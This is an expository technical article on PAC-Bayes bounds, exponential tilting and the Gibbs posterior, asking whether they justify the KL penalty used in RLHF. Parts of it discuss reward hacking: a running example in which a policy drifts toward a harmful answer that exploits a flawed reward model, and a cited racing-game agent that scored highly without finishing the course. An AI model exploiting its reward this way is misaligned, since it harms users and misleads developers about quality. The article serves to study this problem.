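# PAC-Bayes bounds and the Gibbs posterior as a justification for KL-penalized choice

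## Background: choosing by an imperfect score

KL-penalized choice is a method for making decisions with an imperfect score. The decision-maker picks a probability distribution over options, instead of the single highest-scoring option, and gives up some expected score to keep that distribution close to a reference, such as the behaviour of an existing system. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are. Developers of language models use the method to keep a model from exploiting flaws in a learned measure of answer quality.

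PAC-Bayes theory, a part of statistical learning theory, offers a mathematical argument for the method ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). It bounds how much worse a randomized predictor may do on new data than on the finite sample used to choose it. The bounds contain a KL term, and minimizing the simplest of them gives the same formula as KL-penalized choice. But a score can be misleading because it measures the wrong thing, not only because it comes from a finite sample, and it is much less clear whether the theory helps in that case.

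### Why the highest score disappoints

Suppose a firm must pick one of several projects using unbiased estimates of their values, meaning that each estimate may be too high or too low but is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that if the firm picks the project with the highest estimate, it should still expect that project to be worth less than estimated. A project ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate happened to be too high.

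*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let *a* be the project with the highest estimate and *b* the truly best project. *a*'s true value is at most *b*'s, so *a*'s overestimate (its estimate minus its true value) is at least *a*'s estimate minus *b*'s true value. *a*'s estimate is at least *b*'s, so this difference is at least *b*'s overestimate. Which project is *b* does not depend on the noise, so *b*'s overestimate averages zero, and *a*'s averages zero or more.

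The effect can be large. In Smith and Winkler's simulations, which Ben-Haim reproduces, three projects have equal true values and independent, normally distributed errors. The project with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and by 1.54 when there are ten projects. The effect is largest when the true values are equal. When one project is clearly better than the rest, noise rarely changes the choice and the expected disappointment is smaller.

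Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The firm combines each estimate with a prior belief about the project's value, which pulls extreme estimates towards what seemed plausible beforehand, and then ranks the projects by the result. This removes the expected disappointment if the prior and the noise model are right. Ben-Haim asks where a decision-maker is supposed to get these distributions, which seems a fair worry.

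Computers that search over decision rules run into the same problem. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that even when a predictive model is highly accurate on its training data, the search can settle on a rule whose predicted value is far above its true value.

### Sampling error and misspecification error

Call the score the proxy reward U, and call the thing the designer wants maximized the true reward V. The proxy error Δ = U − V is the amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward of an action. Often the designer does not know even U exactly and has only an estimate Û from a finite sample. For a given way of choosing, π, let Û(π), U(π) and V(π) be the estimated proxy reward, the expected proxy reward and the expected true reward. Then

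Û(π) − V(π) = [Û(π) − U(π)] + [U(π) − V(π)].

The first bracket is sampling error. The second is misspecification error, which equals the average of Δ over the actions that π takes.

More data shrink the first bracket at a known rate. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, works with losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the sample has n independent observations, the expected loss of a predictor fixed in advance exceeds its sample average by more than √(log(1/ε)/(2n)) with probability at most ε. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, this margin is about 0.039. The guarantee does not cover a predictor picked because it did well on the sample, for the reason Smith and Winkler gave. Covering the best of M candidates requires replacing log(1/ε) with log(M/ε), which raises the margin to about 0.070 for a thousand candidates.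 A hundred times as much data reduces it to about 0.007. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this argument to infinite sets of candidates by replacing log M with a KL divergence.

The second bracket does not contain n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, gives the example of a model that learns to predict the quality of answers. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the model may come to reward length itself. Selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, cites an agent that learned a racing video game from a misspecified reward and got a high score without completing the course, a failure that measuring the score more precisely would not have prevented.

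Knowing the proxy U exactly is in one respect worse than having noisy estimates of it, because the designer will then find the action that U overrates most whenever that action has the highest score. With noisy estimates, the designer may overlook it.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make the same distinction between errors of learning and errors in the objective. A system that satisfied its stated objective perfectly could still depart from what the developer meant. They argue that nobody can correctly write down an objective for an aim as broad as satisfying human preferences. The distinction does not depend on this strong claim, because a score that overrates even one action already contains an error in the objective.

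Whether an error counts as sampling error depends on which sample is meant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model to predict human judgements of text, then trains a language model to score well on that reward model. The reward model is trained on a finite set of judgements, so part of its error began as sampling error, but once its training ends, that error is a fixed feature of U. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) treats sampling error and reward model error separately. The sampling error shrinks as the number of prompts and sampled responses grows. The reward model's error is its average mistake on the responses that the trained language model produces, and scoring more responses with the same reward model does not reduce it. The paper also counts a third error, which arises because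 practitioners truncate extreme values when they estimate the KL penalty. More human judgements could reduce the reward model's error, but not the part that comes from biases in the judgements themselves.

People often summarize the problem with proxies as Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several mechanisms, two of which matter here. In the regressional case, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. The tallest player is probably good, but less good than their height suggests, and a Bayesian correction like Smith and Winkler's removes most of this error. In the extremal case, optimization reaches a region where the correlation no longer holds. This is harder to anticipate because it doesn't show up in ordinary cases. One precaution is to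 stay among options typical enough for the correlation to hold.

### Density ratio and KL divergence

A reference distribution π0 over actions makes "typical" precise. It might describe what a language model writes before any training on rewards, or what a hospital's doctors currently prescribe. The decision-maker chooses a new distribution π and draws an action from it at random. A small departure from the reference then means a small change in the probabilities of actions.

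The density ratio π(a)/π0(a) is the factor by which the new distribution raises or lowers the probability of action *a*. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, with the average taken under the new distribution:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) log( π(a)/π0(a) ).

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Suppose there are two actions, to which the reference gives probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the new distribution gives each 0.5. The density ratios are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and 0.5/0.1 = 5. With natural logarithms,

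KL(π‖π0) = 0.5 × log 0.56 + 0.5 × log 5 ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511.

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.368, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. KL-penalized choice usually puts the new distribution first, as above. In this order, the penalty is large when the new distribution puts a lot of probability where the reference puts little.

If the reference gives an action probability zero, any distribution that gives it positive probability has infinite KL divergence from the reference, and so an infinite penalty. This rarely rules anything out for language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that these models usually give every token (a word or piece of a word) some probability, although the probability of a whole response can be extremely small.

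A distribution can have a low KL divergence from the reference and still have a high density ratio for some actions. Suppose the reference gives a rare action probability 0.001, and the new distribution raises this to 0.01 while scaling the other probabilities down evenly. The density ratio for the rare action is 10, twice the largest ratio in the previous calculation, but the KL divergence is only about 0.014 because the logarithm of 10 has a weight of just 0.01 in the average. Whether this increase is acceptable depends on how bad the rare action is, which KL divergence does not measure. Rules such as quantilizers limit the density ratio directly.

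### The penalized objective

KL-penalized choice maximizes

E_π[U] − β KL(π‖π0),

the expected proxy reward minus a penalty, where the number β > 0 sets the penalty's strength. In the two-action case, let the first action have reward 0 and the second reward 1. Moving from the reference to even odds raises the expected reward from 0.1 to 0.5 and costs 0.511β. The move is therefore an improvement on the reference if β is below about 0.78. The best distribution of all turns out to be the reference reweighted by the exponential of U/β, an operation with the name of exponential tilting.

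RLHF is the main use of this objective. The reference is usually the model before reward training. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use such a KL penalty. To estimate the KL divergence, the trainer samples responses, subtracts each one's log-probability under the reference from its log-probability under the current model, and averages the differences. Without enough restraint, Lambert reports, a model can start to repeat text, suddenly switch languages, or produce readable reasoning with badly wrong answers.

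Other reinforcement learning algorithms had limited KL for a reason closer to sampling error. Kwa and colleagues explain that estimates of each action's merit stay reliable when the policy stays near the one that collected the data. In RLHF the model generates fresh responses as it learns, so those estimates are accurate anyway, and the remaining error is in the reward function. Kwa and colleagues consider limiting the damage from that error to be the KL penalty's main purpose in RLHF, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, gives the same reason. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the KL term as a last resort that "does not repair the proxy itself," because the policy still maximizes a wrong proxy, only over a smaller region.

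Developers drop the penalty in some settings, mainly where a program can check the answer and no learned reward model is needed. In *Lecture 10* of his course on the subject, Lambert lists the language models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among those trained without the penalty. In TMax, a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his co-authors found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero. Lambert's explanation is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization. This fits the idea that the penalty guards against a flawed reward, though GLM-5's developers removed it for another reason, to speed up improvement.

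### Actions and hypotheses

The KL term in the objective above compares distributions over actions, which for a language model are the possible responses to a prompt. In PAC-Bayes theory, it normally compares distributions over hypotheses, meaning whole predictors or the parameter settings that define them. In one procedure that Alquier describes, the learner uses the data to determine a distribution over parameter settings, called the posterior Q, then draws one setting at random and uses the resulting predictor. The KL term compares Q with a prior P, which the learner fixes before seeing the data.

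The KL divergence between two distributions over hypotheses can be infinite even when the divergence between the distributions over actions that they produce is zero. For example, swapping two hidden units in a neural network, together with all their connections, changes the parameters but leaves every output the same. If P puts all its weight on the original network and Q on the altered one, KL(Q‖P) is infinite. The divergence over hypotheses is always at least as large as the divergence over actions. The two are equal when each hypothesis has the form "always take action *a*", with one hypothesis for each action, because drawing a hypothesis is then the same as drawing an action.

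Tang and colleagues' theory of RLHF contains both a KL training penalty and a PAC-Bayes prior. The penalty compares distributions over responses, while the prior is a distribution over the model's parameters. A theorem about KL(Q‖P) therefore does not by itself justify penalizing KL(π‖π0), even though the formulas look alike.

### A running example

Suppose a system chooses among three actions: giving an ordinary answer to a user's question, giving a good answer, or giving an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model and does real harm.

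| Action | Reference probability π0 | Proxy reward U | True reward V | Proxy error Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.899 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 2 | −10 | 12 |

The expected true reward of the reference is 0.1 × 1 + 0.001 × (−10) = 0.09, and its expected proxy reward is 0.102. The system knows U exactly, so there is no sampling error. The only problem is that the proxy overrates the exploit by 12 points. PAC-Bayes theory justifies a KL penalty with a theorem about sampling error. Does that theorem also justify the penalty as a protection against misspecification?

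## The variational formula behind exponential tilting

KL-penalized choice and PAC-Bayes theory both rest on the Donsker–Varadhan variational formula from probability theory. "Variational" means that the formula expresses a quantity as the best value of an optimization problem. The problem here is to choose a distribution, and the solution is an exponentially tilted one. PAC-Bayes proofs use the formula to bound how much an average can rise when one distribution replaces another.

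### The formula and its proof

Let h be a function that assigns a number to each action, and suppose for now that h is bounded. Then

log E_π0[exp h] = sup over π of { E_π[h] − KL(π‖π0) }.

The left side is the logarithm of the average of exp(h) under the reference. On the right, "sup" (supremum) means the least upper bound over all distributions π.

The proof uses the tilted distribution

π_h(a) = π0(a) exp(h(a)) / E_π0[exp h],

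which multiplies each reference probability by exp(h(a)) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For any distribution π, this definition gives

log( π(a)/π_h(a) ) = log( π(a)/π0(a) ) − h(a) + log E_π0[exp h].

Averaging both sides under π turns the two log ratios into KL divergences:

KL(π‖π_h) = KL(π‖π0) − E_π[h] + log E_π0[exp h].

Rearranging,

E_π[h] − KL(π‖π0) = log E_π0[exp h] − KL(π‖π_h).

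The left side is the thing to maximize. On the right, only KL(π‖π_h) depends on π, and it is never negative and is zero only when π = π_h. So the maximum is log E_π0[exp h], and π_h is the only distribution that reaches it. (A π with infinite KL divergence from the reference cannot compete.)

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, points out that this argument requires only that KL divergence is never negative, with no calculus or convexity theory. This fact follows from applying log x ≤ x − 1 to x = π0(a)/π(a) and averaging under π.

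Alquier credits Kullback with the version of this result for finite sets and Donsker and Varadhan with the general one. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) traces it further back, to essentially the same principle in Gibbs' work on the foundations of statistical physics. In that setting, −h is the energy of a state and π_h is the Boltzmann–Gibbs distribution. *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* explains that this distribution minimizes average energy minus entropy, and that the minimum is the free energy. Control theorists and reinforcement learning researchers later derived the exponential form in their own settings. According to Dymetman, people who fine-tune language models then largely rediscovered it.

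### The best KL-penalized policy

KL-penalized choice maximizes E_π[U] − β KL(π‖π0). Dividing this objective by β does not change which policy is best, and it produces the problem in the formula with h = U/β. The unique best policy is therefore

π_β(a) = π0(a) exp(U(a)/β) / Z, where Z = E_π0[exp(U/β)],

and its penalized reward is β log Z.

Any other policy π falls short of this value by exactly β KL(π‖π_β). *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this identity to prove the result for language models. For a language model, the reference gives a separate distribution over responses for each prompt, so each prompt has its own Z. The objective averages over prompts, and the solution for one prompt does not affect the others.

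For two actions *a* and *b*, Z cancels:

log( π_β(a)/π_β(b) ) = log( π0(a)/π0(b) ) + ( U(a) − U(b) )/β.

This version shows that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the tilted distribution. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. If one action is ten times less likely than another under the reference, its reward must be higher by β log 10, or about 2.3β, for the two to become equally likely.

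Given the two policies, one can also solve the equation for the reward difference, as direct preference optimization does. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that this method eliminates the explicit reward and trains the language model with a supervised loss on the policy's log-probabilities.

Dymetman derives another property from the same identity. Among all distributions with a given expected proxy reward, the tilted one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. Whether tilting also obtains true reward with little KL divergence depends on the proxy.

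Repeated tilts also add up. If a developer tilts the reference with β = 1, uses the result as the new reference and tilts again with β = 1, this is equivalent to tilting the original reference once with β = 0.5. After m rounds with the same β, the effective penalty strength is β/m, so a developer who keeps resetting the reference weakens the penalty relative to the original model.

The results above describe the exact optimum over all possible policies, but actual training adjusts a model's parameters a finite number of times and may stop well short of it. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, measured how closely training follows the formula. They trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B on two small tasks, choosing the next of 8 safety tests and the next of 12 checkpoints in a physics problem. They ran eight rounds, resetting the reference between rounds as in the previous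 paragraph, and repeatedly sampled the model's choices from each starting point. The predicted and measured changes in the choice probabilities had correlations of 0.76 and 0.89.

Before making these comparisons, Song and Zhu fitted a scale factor for each task. Training behaved as if β were 3.04 times its nominal value in the safety task and 3.45 times in the physics task. So the formula predicted the pattern of the changes fairly well, but the model moved much less than the nominal β implied. These tasks offer a handful of options at each step, and predicting the probabilities of long free-form answers would be a much harder test.

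### Large and small penalties

As β grows, U/β goes to zero for every action and the best policy approaches the reference. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy concentrates on the actions with the highest proxy reward among those the reference gives positive probability. Actions that tie for the highest reward keep their relative reference probabilities. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, use the same objective, with a loss instead of a reward, to model neural network training. They treat β as a temperature, and as it falls, the distribution over the network's parameters moves from its starting point towards the optimum.

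The optimal value β log Z lies between the reference's expected proxy reward and the highest proxy reward. It is at least the reference's expected reward because keeping the reference incurs no penalty, and at most the highest reward because the penalty is never negative.

The expected proxy reward rises as the penalty weakens. Write λ = 1/β, and let π1 and π2 be the best policies for λ1 < λ2. Dymetman's identity, applied once in each direction and added up, gives

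(λ2 − λ1) × ( E_π2[U] − E_π1[U] ) = KL(π1‖π2) + KL(π2‖π1).

The right side is positive unless the two policies are identical, so the weaker penalty always gives the higher expected proxy reward. (Song and Zhu used this relation to fit their scale factors.)

The expected true reward, by contrast, can fall as λ increases. Each action's probability π(a) changes with λ at the rate π(a)(U(a) − E_π[U]), so the expected true reward changes at the rate Cov_π(U, V), the covariance of proxy and true reward under the current policy. It rises as long as actions with higher proxy rewards also tend to have higher true rewards, and it falls once the covariance turns negative. The covariance can change sign because the policy changes with λ.

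This happens in the running example of the ordinary, good and exploiting answers. For β = 1, tilting multiplies the good answer's reference probability by e ≈ 2.72 and the exploit's by e² ≈ 7.39. The weights become 0.899, 0.272 and 0.0074, which sum to Z ≈ 1.178. Dividing by Z gives the row below the reference row, and the other rows follow in the same way.

| β | P(good) | P(exploit) | KL from reference | Expected proxy reward | Optimal value β log Z | Expected true reward |
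|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.102 | n/a | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.006 | 0.079 | 0.243 | 0.164 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.437 | 0.032 | 0.476 | 0.501 | 0.263 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.585 | 0.319 | 2.657 | 1.223 | 0.559 | −2.61 |

Under the reference, Cov(U, V) is about 0.07. Good answers score well on both measures and the exploit is too rare to matter, so mild tilting helps. The expected true reward peaks at about 0.18, near β = 0.72. Below β ≈ 0.48 the policy is worse than the reference, and at β = 0.1 it chooses the exploit 99.5% of the time.

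The penalty helps, since a policy without one would always choose the exploit and get −10. But the designer has to find a suitable β and can compute every column of the table except the last. The expected proxy reward keeps rising throughout the true reward's decline. Resetting the reference causes the same problem. One round at β = 1 nearly doubles the true reward, but four such rounds produce the policy in the bottom row.

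### When no best policy exists

Z = E_π0[exp(U/β)] is always finite with finitely many actions, but it can be infinite with infinitely many, and then the penalized objective has no upper bound. If the reward is capped at M, the formula applies and gives an optimal value of β log E_π0[exp(min(U, M)/β)], which grows without limit as M rises. The uncapped reward is at least as large as the capped one, so its penalized objective is also unbounded.

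If the reward is bounded above, the moment is finite. Otherwise, whether it is finite depends on how fast the upper tail of U falls under the reference. If the probability that U exceeds u is exp(−u), the moment is finite for β > 1 and infinite for β ≤ 1. If the tail falls only as a power of u, the moment is infinite for every β, so no KL penalty of this form is strong enough.

When h is unbounded, the tilted distribution can fail to reach the supremum even if the exponential moment is finite. Buhai (2026), in *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes*, states the formula under that moment condition but also requires E_π0[|h| exp h] to be finite before concluding that the tilted distribution reaches the supremum. Dymetman's statement omits this second condition. For example, let the actions be the positive integers k, with reference probabilities proportional to exp(−k)/k², and let h(k) = k.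 The tilted probabilities are proportional to 1/k², which can be normalized, but the average of h and the KL divergence are both infinite, so the objective is undefined (infinity minus infinity). Other distributions come arbitrarily close to the supremum, but none reaches it.

### A bound on averages under a new distribution

The formula has a second use that involves no optimization over policies. A supremum is at least as large as each value it covers, so for every distribution π,

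E_π[h] ≤ KL(π‖π0) + log E_π0[exp h].

This is a change-of-measure inequality. It bounds the average of h under the new distribution by the KL divergence plus a log-moment, log E_π0[exp h], which depends only on h and the reference. Knowing how h behaves under the reference therefore gives a bound for every other distribution at once, including ones chosen later. This is important in PAC-Bayes theory because the learner chooses the posterior after seeing the data. *Information from coincidences* (2026) describes the formula as the core "change of measure" lemma of PAC-Bayes theory. The tilted distribution is the Gibbs posterior when hypotheses replace actions and h is −λ times the empirical risk.

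*Girsanov theory under a finite entropy condition* (2011) proves the inequality for any h, bounded or not, that has a finite exponential moment under π0 and whose negative part has a finite average under π. It also shows that KL(π‖π0) is the supremum of E_π[h] − log E_π0[exp h] over such functions, so no smaller quantity could replace the KL divergence for every h. Setting h = log(π/π0) makes the two sides equal when π has positive probability wherever π0 does.

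Applying the inequality to t × h, for a number t > 0, and dividing by t gives a more flexible version:

E_π[h] ≤ KL(π‖π0)/t + (1/t) log E_π0[exp(t h)].

A larger t reduces the cost of the KL divergence but gives more weight to the largest values of h. If h stays within an interval of width C, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the log-moment by t E_π0[h] + t²C²/8. Choosing the best t then yields

E_π[h] ≤ E_π0[h] + C √( KL(π‖π0)/2 ).

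*Information on trajectories* (2026) describes this kind of result as a relative-entropy budget (relative entropy is another name for KL divergence) that limits how far a change of measure can move a mean. In the running example, the policy for β = 1 has a KL divergence of 0.079 and U has a range of 2, so the expected proxy reward can rise by at most 0.40. It actually rises by 0.14.

The bound can be much tighter if one knows more about h than its range. Let h equal 1 for the exploit and 0 for the other answers, so that its average is the probability of the exploit. For a KL divergence of 0.079, the square-root bound allows this probability to reach 0.20. The exact log-moment depends on how rare the exploit is under the reference, and using it with t = 3.5 lowers the limit to 0.032.

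No better limit can be derived from the KL divergence alone. A policy that raises the exploit's probability to 0.032 and scales the other two probabilities down by the same factor has the same KL divergence, 0.079, as the tilted policy for β = 1. Its expected true reward is about −0.22, compared with 0.17 for the tilted policy.

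## PAC-Bayes bounds and why the Gibbs posterior minimizes them

In PAC-Bayes theory, a learner uses a sample of n observations to choose among hypotheses. Let R(θ) be the risk of hypothesis θ, its expected loss on new data, and let r(θ) be its empirical risk, its average loss on the sample. The learner wants a low R but can compute only r. Alquier presents PAC-Bayes bounds as a generalization of the union bound, an elementary way to make a bound hold for many hypotheses at once.

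### The price of choosing among M predictors

The union bound is the source of the log(M/ε) in the earlier margin for the best of M candidates. If losses lie between 0 and C, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that R(θ) exceeds r(θ) + s to exp(−2ns²/C²) for each predictor. The probability that at least one of the M predictors exceeds this margin is at most the sum, M exp(−2ns²/C²). Setting the sum equal to ε and solving for s shows that, with probability at least 1 − ε, all of them satisfy

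R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + C √( log(M/ε)/(2n) ).

The bound holds for all the predictors, including the one with the lowest empirical risk. The log M term accounts for choosing a predictor after seeing the data. It grows slowly, only doubling when the number of candidates goes from a thousand to a million.

The learner can divide the failure probability ε unequally by choosing a probability distribution P over the predictors before seeing the data and giving predictor θ the share εP(θ). The margin for θ then contains log(1/P(θ)) in place of log M, so it is smaller for predictors with larger P(θ). The term log(1/P(θ)) equals the KL divergence KL(Q‖P) when Q is the distribution that puts all its probability on θ.

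When the set of hypotheses is continuous, P usually gives each hypothesis probability zero, so this margin is infinite. PAC-Bayes theory avoids the problem by letting the learner choose a distribution Q over many hypotheses and bounding the average risk under Q.

### Catoni's bound, step by step

The simplest such bound is essentially due to Olivier Catoni, and the proof below follows Alquier's. Fix a number λ > 0 and a prior P. For a single hypothesis, the exponential form of Hoeffding's inequality is

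E_S[ exp( λ(R(θ) − r(θ)) ) ] ≤ exp( λ²C²/(8n) ),

where E_S is the average over possible samples. The independence of the observations matters here because it turns the expectation into a product of n factors, one for each observation. The limit on the loss matters because it keeps each factor below exp(λ²C²/(8n²)).

The inequality holds for every θ, so it also holds after averaging over θ under P. Because P does not depend on the sample, the two averages can change places:

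E_S[ E_P[ exp( λ(R − r) ) ] ] ≤ exp( λ²C²/(8n) ).

For any particular sample, the variational formula with h = λ(R − r) rewrites the inner average as the exponential of a supremum over all distributions Q. Moving the right side into the exponent gives

E_S[ exp( sup over Q of { λE_Q[R − r] − KL(Q‖P) } − λ²C²/(8n) ) ] ≤ 1.

The last step is Markov's inequality. A non-negative random quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds 1/ε with probability at most ε. So with probability at least 1 − ε, the exponent is at most log(1/ε). Rearranging, for every Q at once,

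E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[r] + λC²/(8n) + ( KL(Q‖P) + log(1/ε) )/λ.

Since the supremum covers every Q, the learner may choose Q after looking at the data.

The bound applies to the average risk under Q, but a single hypothesis drawn from Q could be much worse. Alquier gives a version for a single draw that replaces the KL divergence with the logarithm of the density ratio Q/P at the drawn hypothesis. This guarantee is weakest for the hypotheses whose probability the learner has raised the most relative to P.

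### What fails without the assumptions

The bound requires the prior P to be chosen independently of the data. Suppose the learner instead picks the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk and sets both P and Q to put all their probability on it. The KL divergence is then zero, so the formula gives the same margin as for a hypothesis fixed in advance. That margin doesn't account for the optimizer's curse, which makes the selected hypothesis's empirical risk lower, on average, than its true risk. The proof fails because it swaps the average over P with the average over datasets, and this step isn't valid when P depends on the data.

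A learner can still use data to build a good prior by splitting the sample, choosing P with one part and evaluating the bound on the other. Alquier describes another method based on differential privacy, which limits how much any one observation can affect the prior. This method adds terms to the bound that grow with the size of that effect.

Like P, λ must be fixed before the sample is drawn, because the proof assumes this. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, report that two earlier papers overlooked this requirement. The proofs in the two papers derived a bound for a fixed λ and then substituted the best λ for the observed data without adjusting the bound for that choice.

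The proof needs bounded losses and independent observations only for its first inequality. Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin (2015), in *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors*, assume instead that the exponential moment is finite on average under the prior. This allows some kinds of dependent data, as well as unbounded losses if the prior gives little probability to hypotheses with extreme losses.

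The proof also assumes that r(θ) equals R(θ) on average over samples, so R is the expected value of whatever loss the learner measured. If that loss is a proxy for something else, the bound still holds, but only for the expected proxy loss.

### The Gibbs posterior

For a fixed λ, the terms λC²/(8n) and log(1/ε)/λ do not depend on Q. Minimizing the bound therefore means minimizing

E_Q[r] + KL(Q‖P)/λ.

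This is the KL-penalized objective with the sign reversed: −r is the reward, P is the reference and 1/λ is the penalty strength β. The unique minimizer is the Gibbs posterior,

Q_λ(θ) = P(θ) exp(−λ r(θ)) / E_P[exp(−λ r)].

Any other Q gives a bound that is higher by KL(Q‖Q_λ)/λ.

The Gibbs posterior is often hard to compute or sample from when there are many parameters. Alquier and colleagues study learners that minimize the same objective over a more convenient family, such as Gaussian distributions. By the identity above, this selects the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the Gibbs posterior. They show that this restriction often leaves the rate of learning unchanged, provided the family contains a distribution close enough to the Gibbs posterior.

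The Gibbs posterior is the ordinary Bayesian posterior when the loss is the negative log-likelihood and λ = n, because exp(−λr) is then the likelihood of the data. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, found that for this loss, minimizing PAC-Bayes bounds also maximizes the marginal likelihood, a standard Bayesian criterion for comparing models. With other losses, the Gibbs posterior doesn't require a probability model of the data.

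### How large λ should be

Consider M predictors with equal prior probabilities, and let Q put all its probability on the one with the lowest empirical risk. The KL divergence is log M, so the bound exceeds the empirical risk by

λC²/(8n) + log(M/ε)/λ.

The first term rises with λ and the second falls. The sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

λ = √( 8n log(M/ε) ) / C,

and its value there is C √( log(M/ε)/(2n) ). This is exactly the margin from the union bound.

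For 1,000 predictors, 10,000 observations, losses between 0 and 1 and a failure probability of 5%, log(M/ε) is about 9.90. The best λ is then about 890, and the bound exceeds the empirical risk by about 0.022, with half of the excess coming from each term. Alquier's tutorial gives a different formula for λ in this case, with the logarithm in the denominator under the square root. This appears to be a slip, since that formula gives a λ of about 90 and a larger excess of 0.111, and his next example has the logarithm in the numerator.

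Because λ grows with the square root of n, the penalty strength 1/λ shrinks as data accumulate. The effect on the Gibbs posterior is large. Take two predictors whose empirical risks differ by 0.01, and keep M and ε as before:

| Observations n | λ | Penalty strength 1/λ | Excess over empirical risk | Odds in favour of the better-scoring predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89 | 0.011 | 0.22 | 2.4 to 1 |
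| 10,000 | 890 | 0.0011 | 0.022 | about 7,300 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,900 | 0.00011 | 0.0022 | about 10³⁸ to 1 |

In the PAC-Bayes argument, the learner stays close to the prior because the sample is small, so the penalty would be unnecessary with unlimited data.

λ can grow even faster, in proportion to n, in problems that satisfy the Bernstein condition discussed by Alquier. Under this condition, a predictor with nearly the lowest possible risk must have nearly the same losses as the best predictor on individual observations, so comparing good predictors is less noisy. If the best of the 1,000 classifiers makes no errors, for example, one of Alquier's theorems applies with λ = n/2 = 5,000, and the Gibbs posterior's true risk, averaged over samples, is at most 0.0055. His general result, which doesn't need the condition, gives a bound of 0.019 with a λ of about 740.

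Outside simple cases, the best λ depends on KL(Q‖P) and therefore on the data. Alquier lists some candidate values in advance and applies the union bound to them, which replaces log(1/ε) with log(N/ε), where N is the number of candidates. If the candidates are the powers of e between 1 and n, there are only ten for n = 10,000. In the case above, the learner could then pick λ after seeing the data, and the excess would rise from 0.022 to 0.025.

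The same calculation works for infinitely many hypotheses. In another of Alquier's examples, the hypotheses are vectors of d parameters, the prior is a Gaussian around zero, and the loss changes gradually with the parameters. A Q concentrated on one vector would have infinite KL divergence, so he uses a narrow Gaussian whose width shrinks as 1/√n. Its KL divergence from the prior is at most (d/2) log n plus a term for how far its centre is from zero. The margin now depends on d instead of log M, and it again shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

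### Comparing the bounds

The dependence on d is a serious problem for neural networks. Alquier considers a small network with about a million weights, each equal to +1 or −1, trained on 10,000 images. Even if the network classifies every training image correctly, the simple bound on its error rate is about 5.9, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. (Alquier prints 13.58, which does not match his formula.) Researchers have therefore looked for tighter bounds. The main ones below apply to losses between 0 and 1.

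McAllester's bound has no λ. With constants that Maurer improved, it is

E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[r] + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/ε) )/(2n) ).

The square root in McAllester's bound is the minimum over λ of λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/ε))/λ. So McAllester's bound is the best of a family of bounds with Catoni's simple form, but with a slightly larger logarithm. For each λ, the best Q is the Gibbs posterior, so the minimizer of McAllester's bound is also a Gibbs posterior. Its λ must satisfy λ = √( 8n( KL(Q_λ‖P) + log(2√n/ε) ) ). The learner can solve this equation after seeing the data.

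Seeger's bound measures the gap between the two risks differently. Let kl(p‖q) be the KL divergence between two coin tosses with probabilities p and q of heads. In Maurer's version,

kl( E_Q[r] ‖ E_Q[R] ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/ε) )/n.

The learner finds the largest value of E_Q[R] that satisfies this inequality. Because kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)², Seeger's bound implies McAllester's and is never worse. It improves on McAllester's most when the empirical risk is close to zero, where the margin shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

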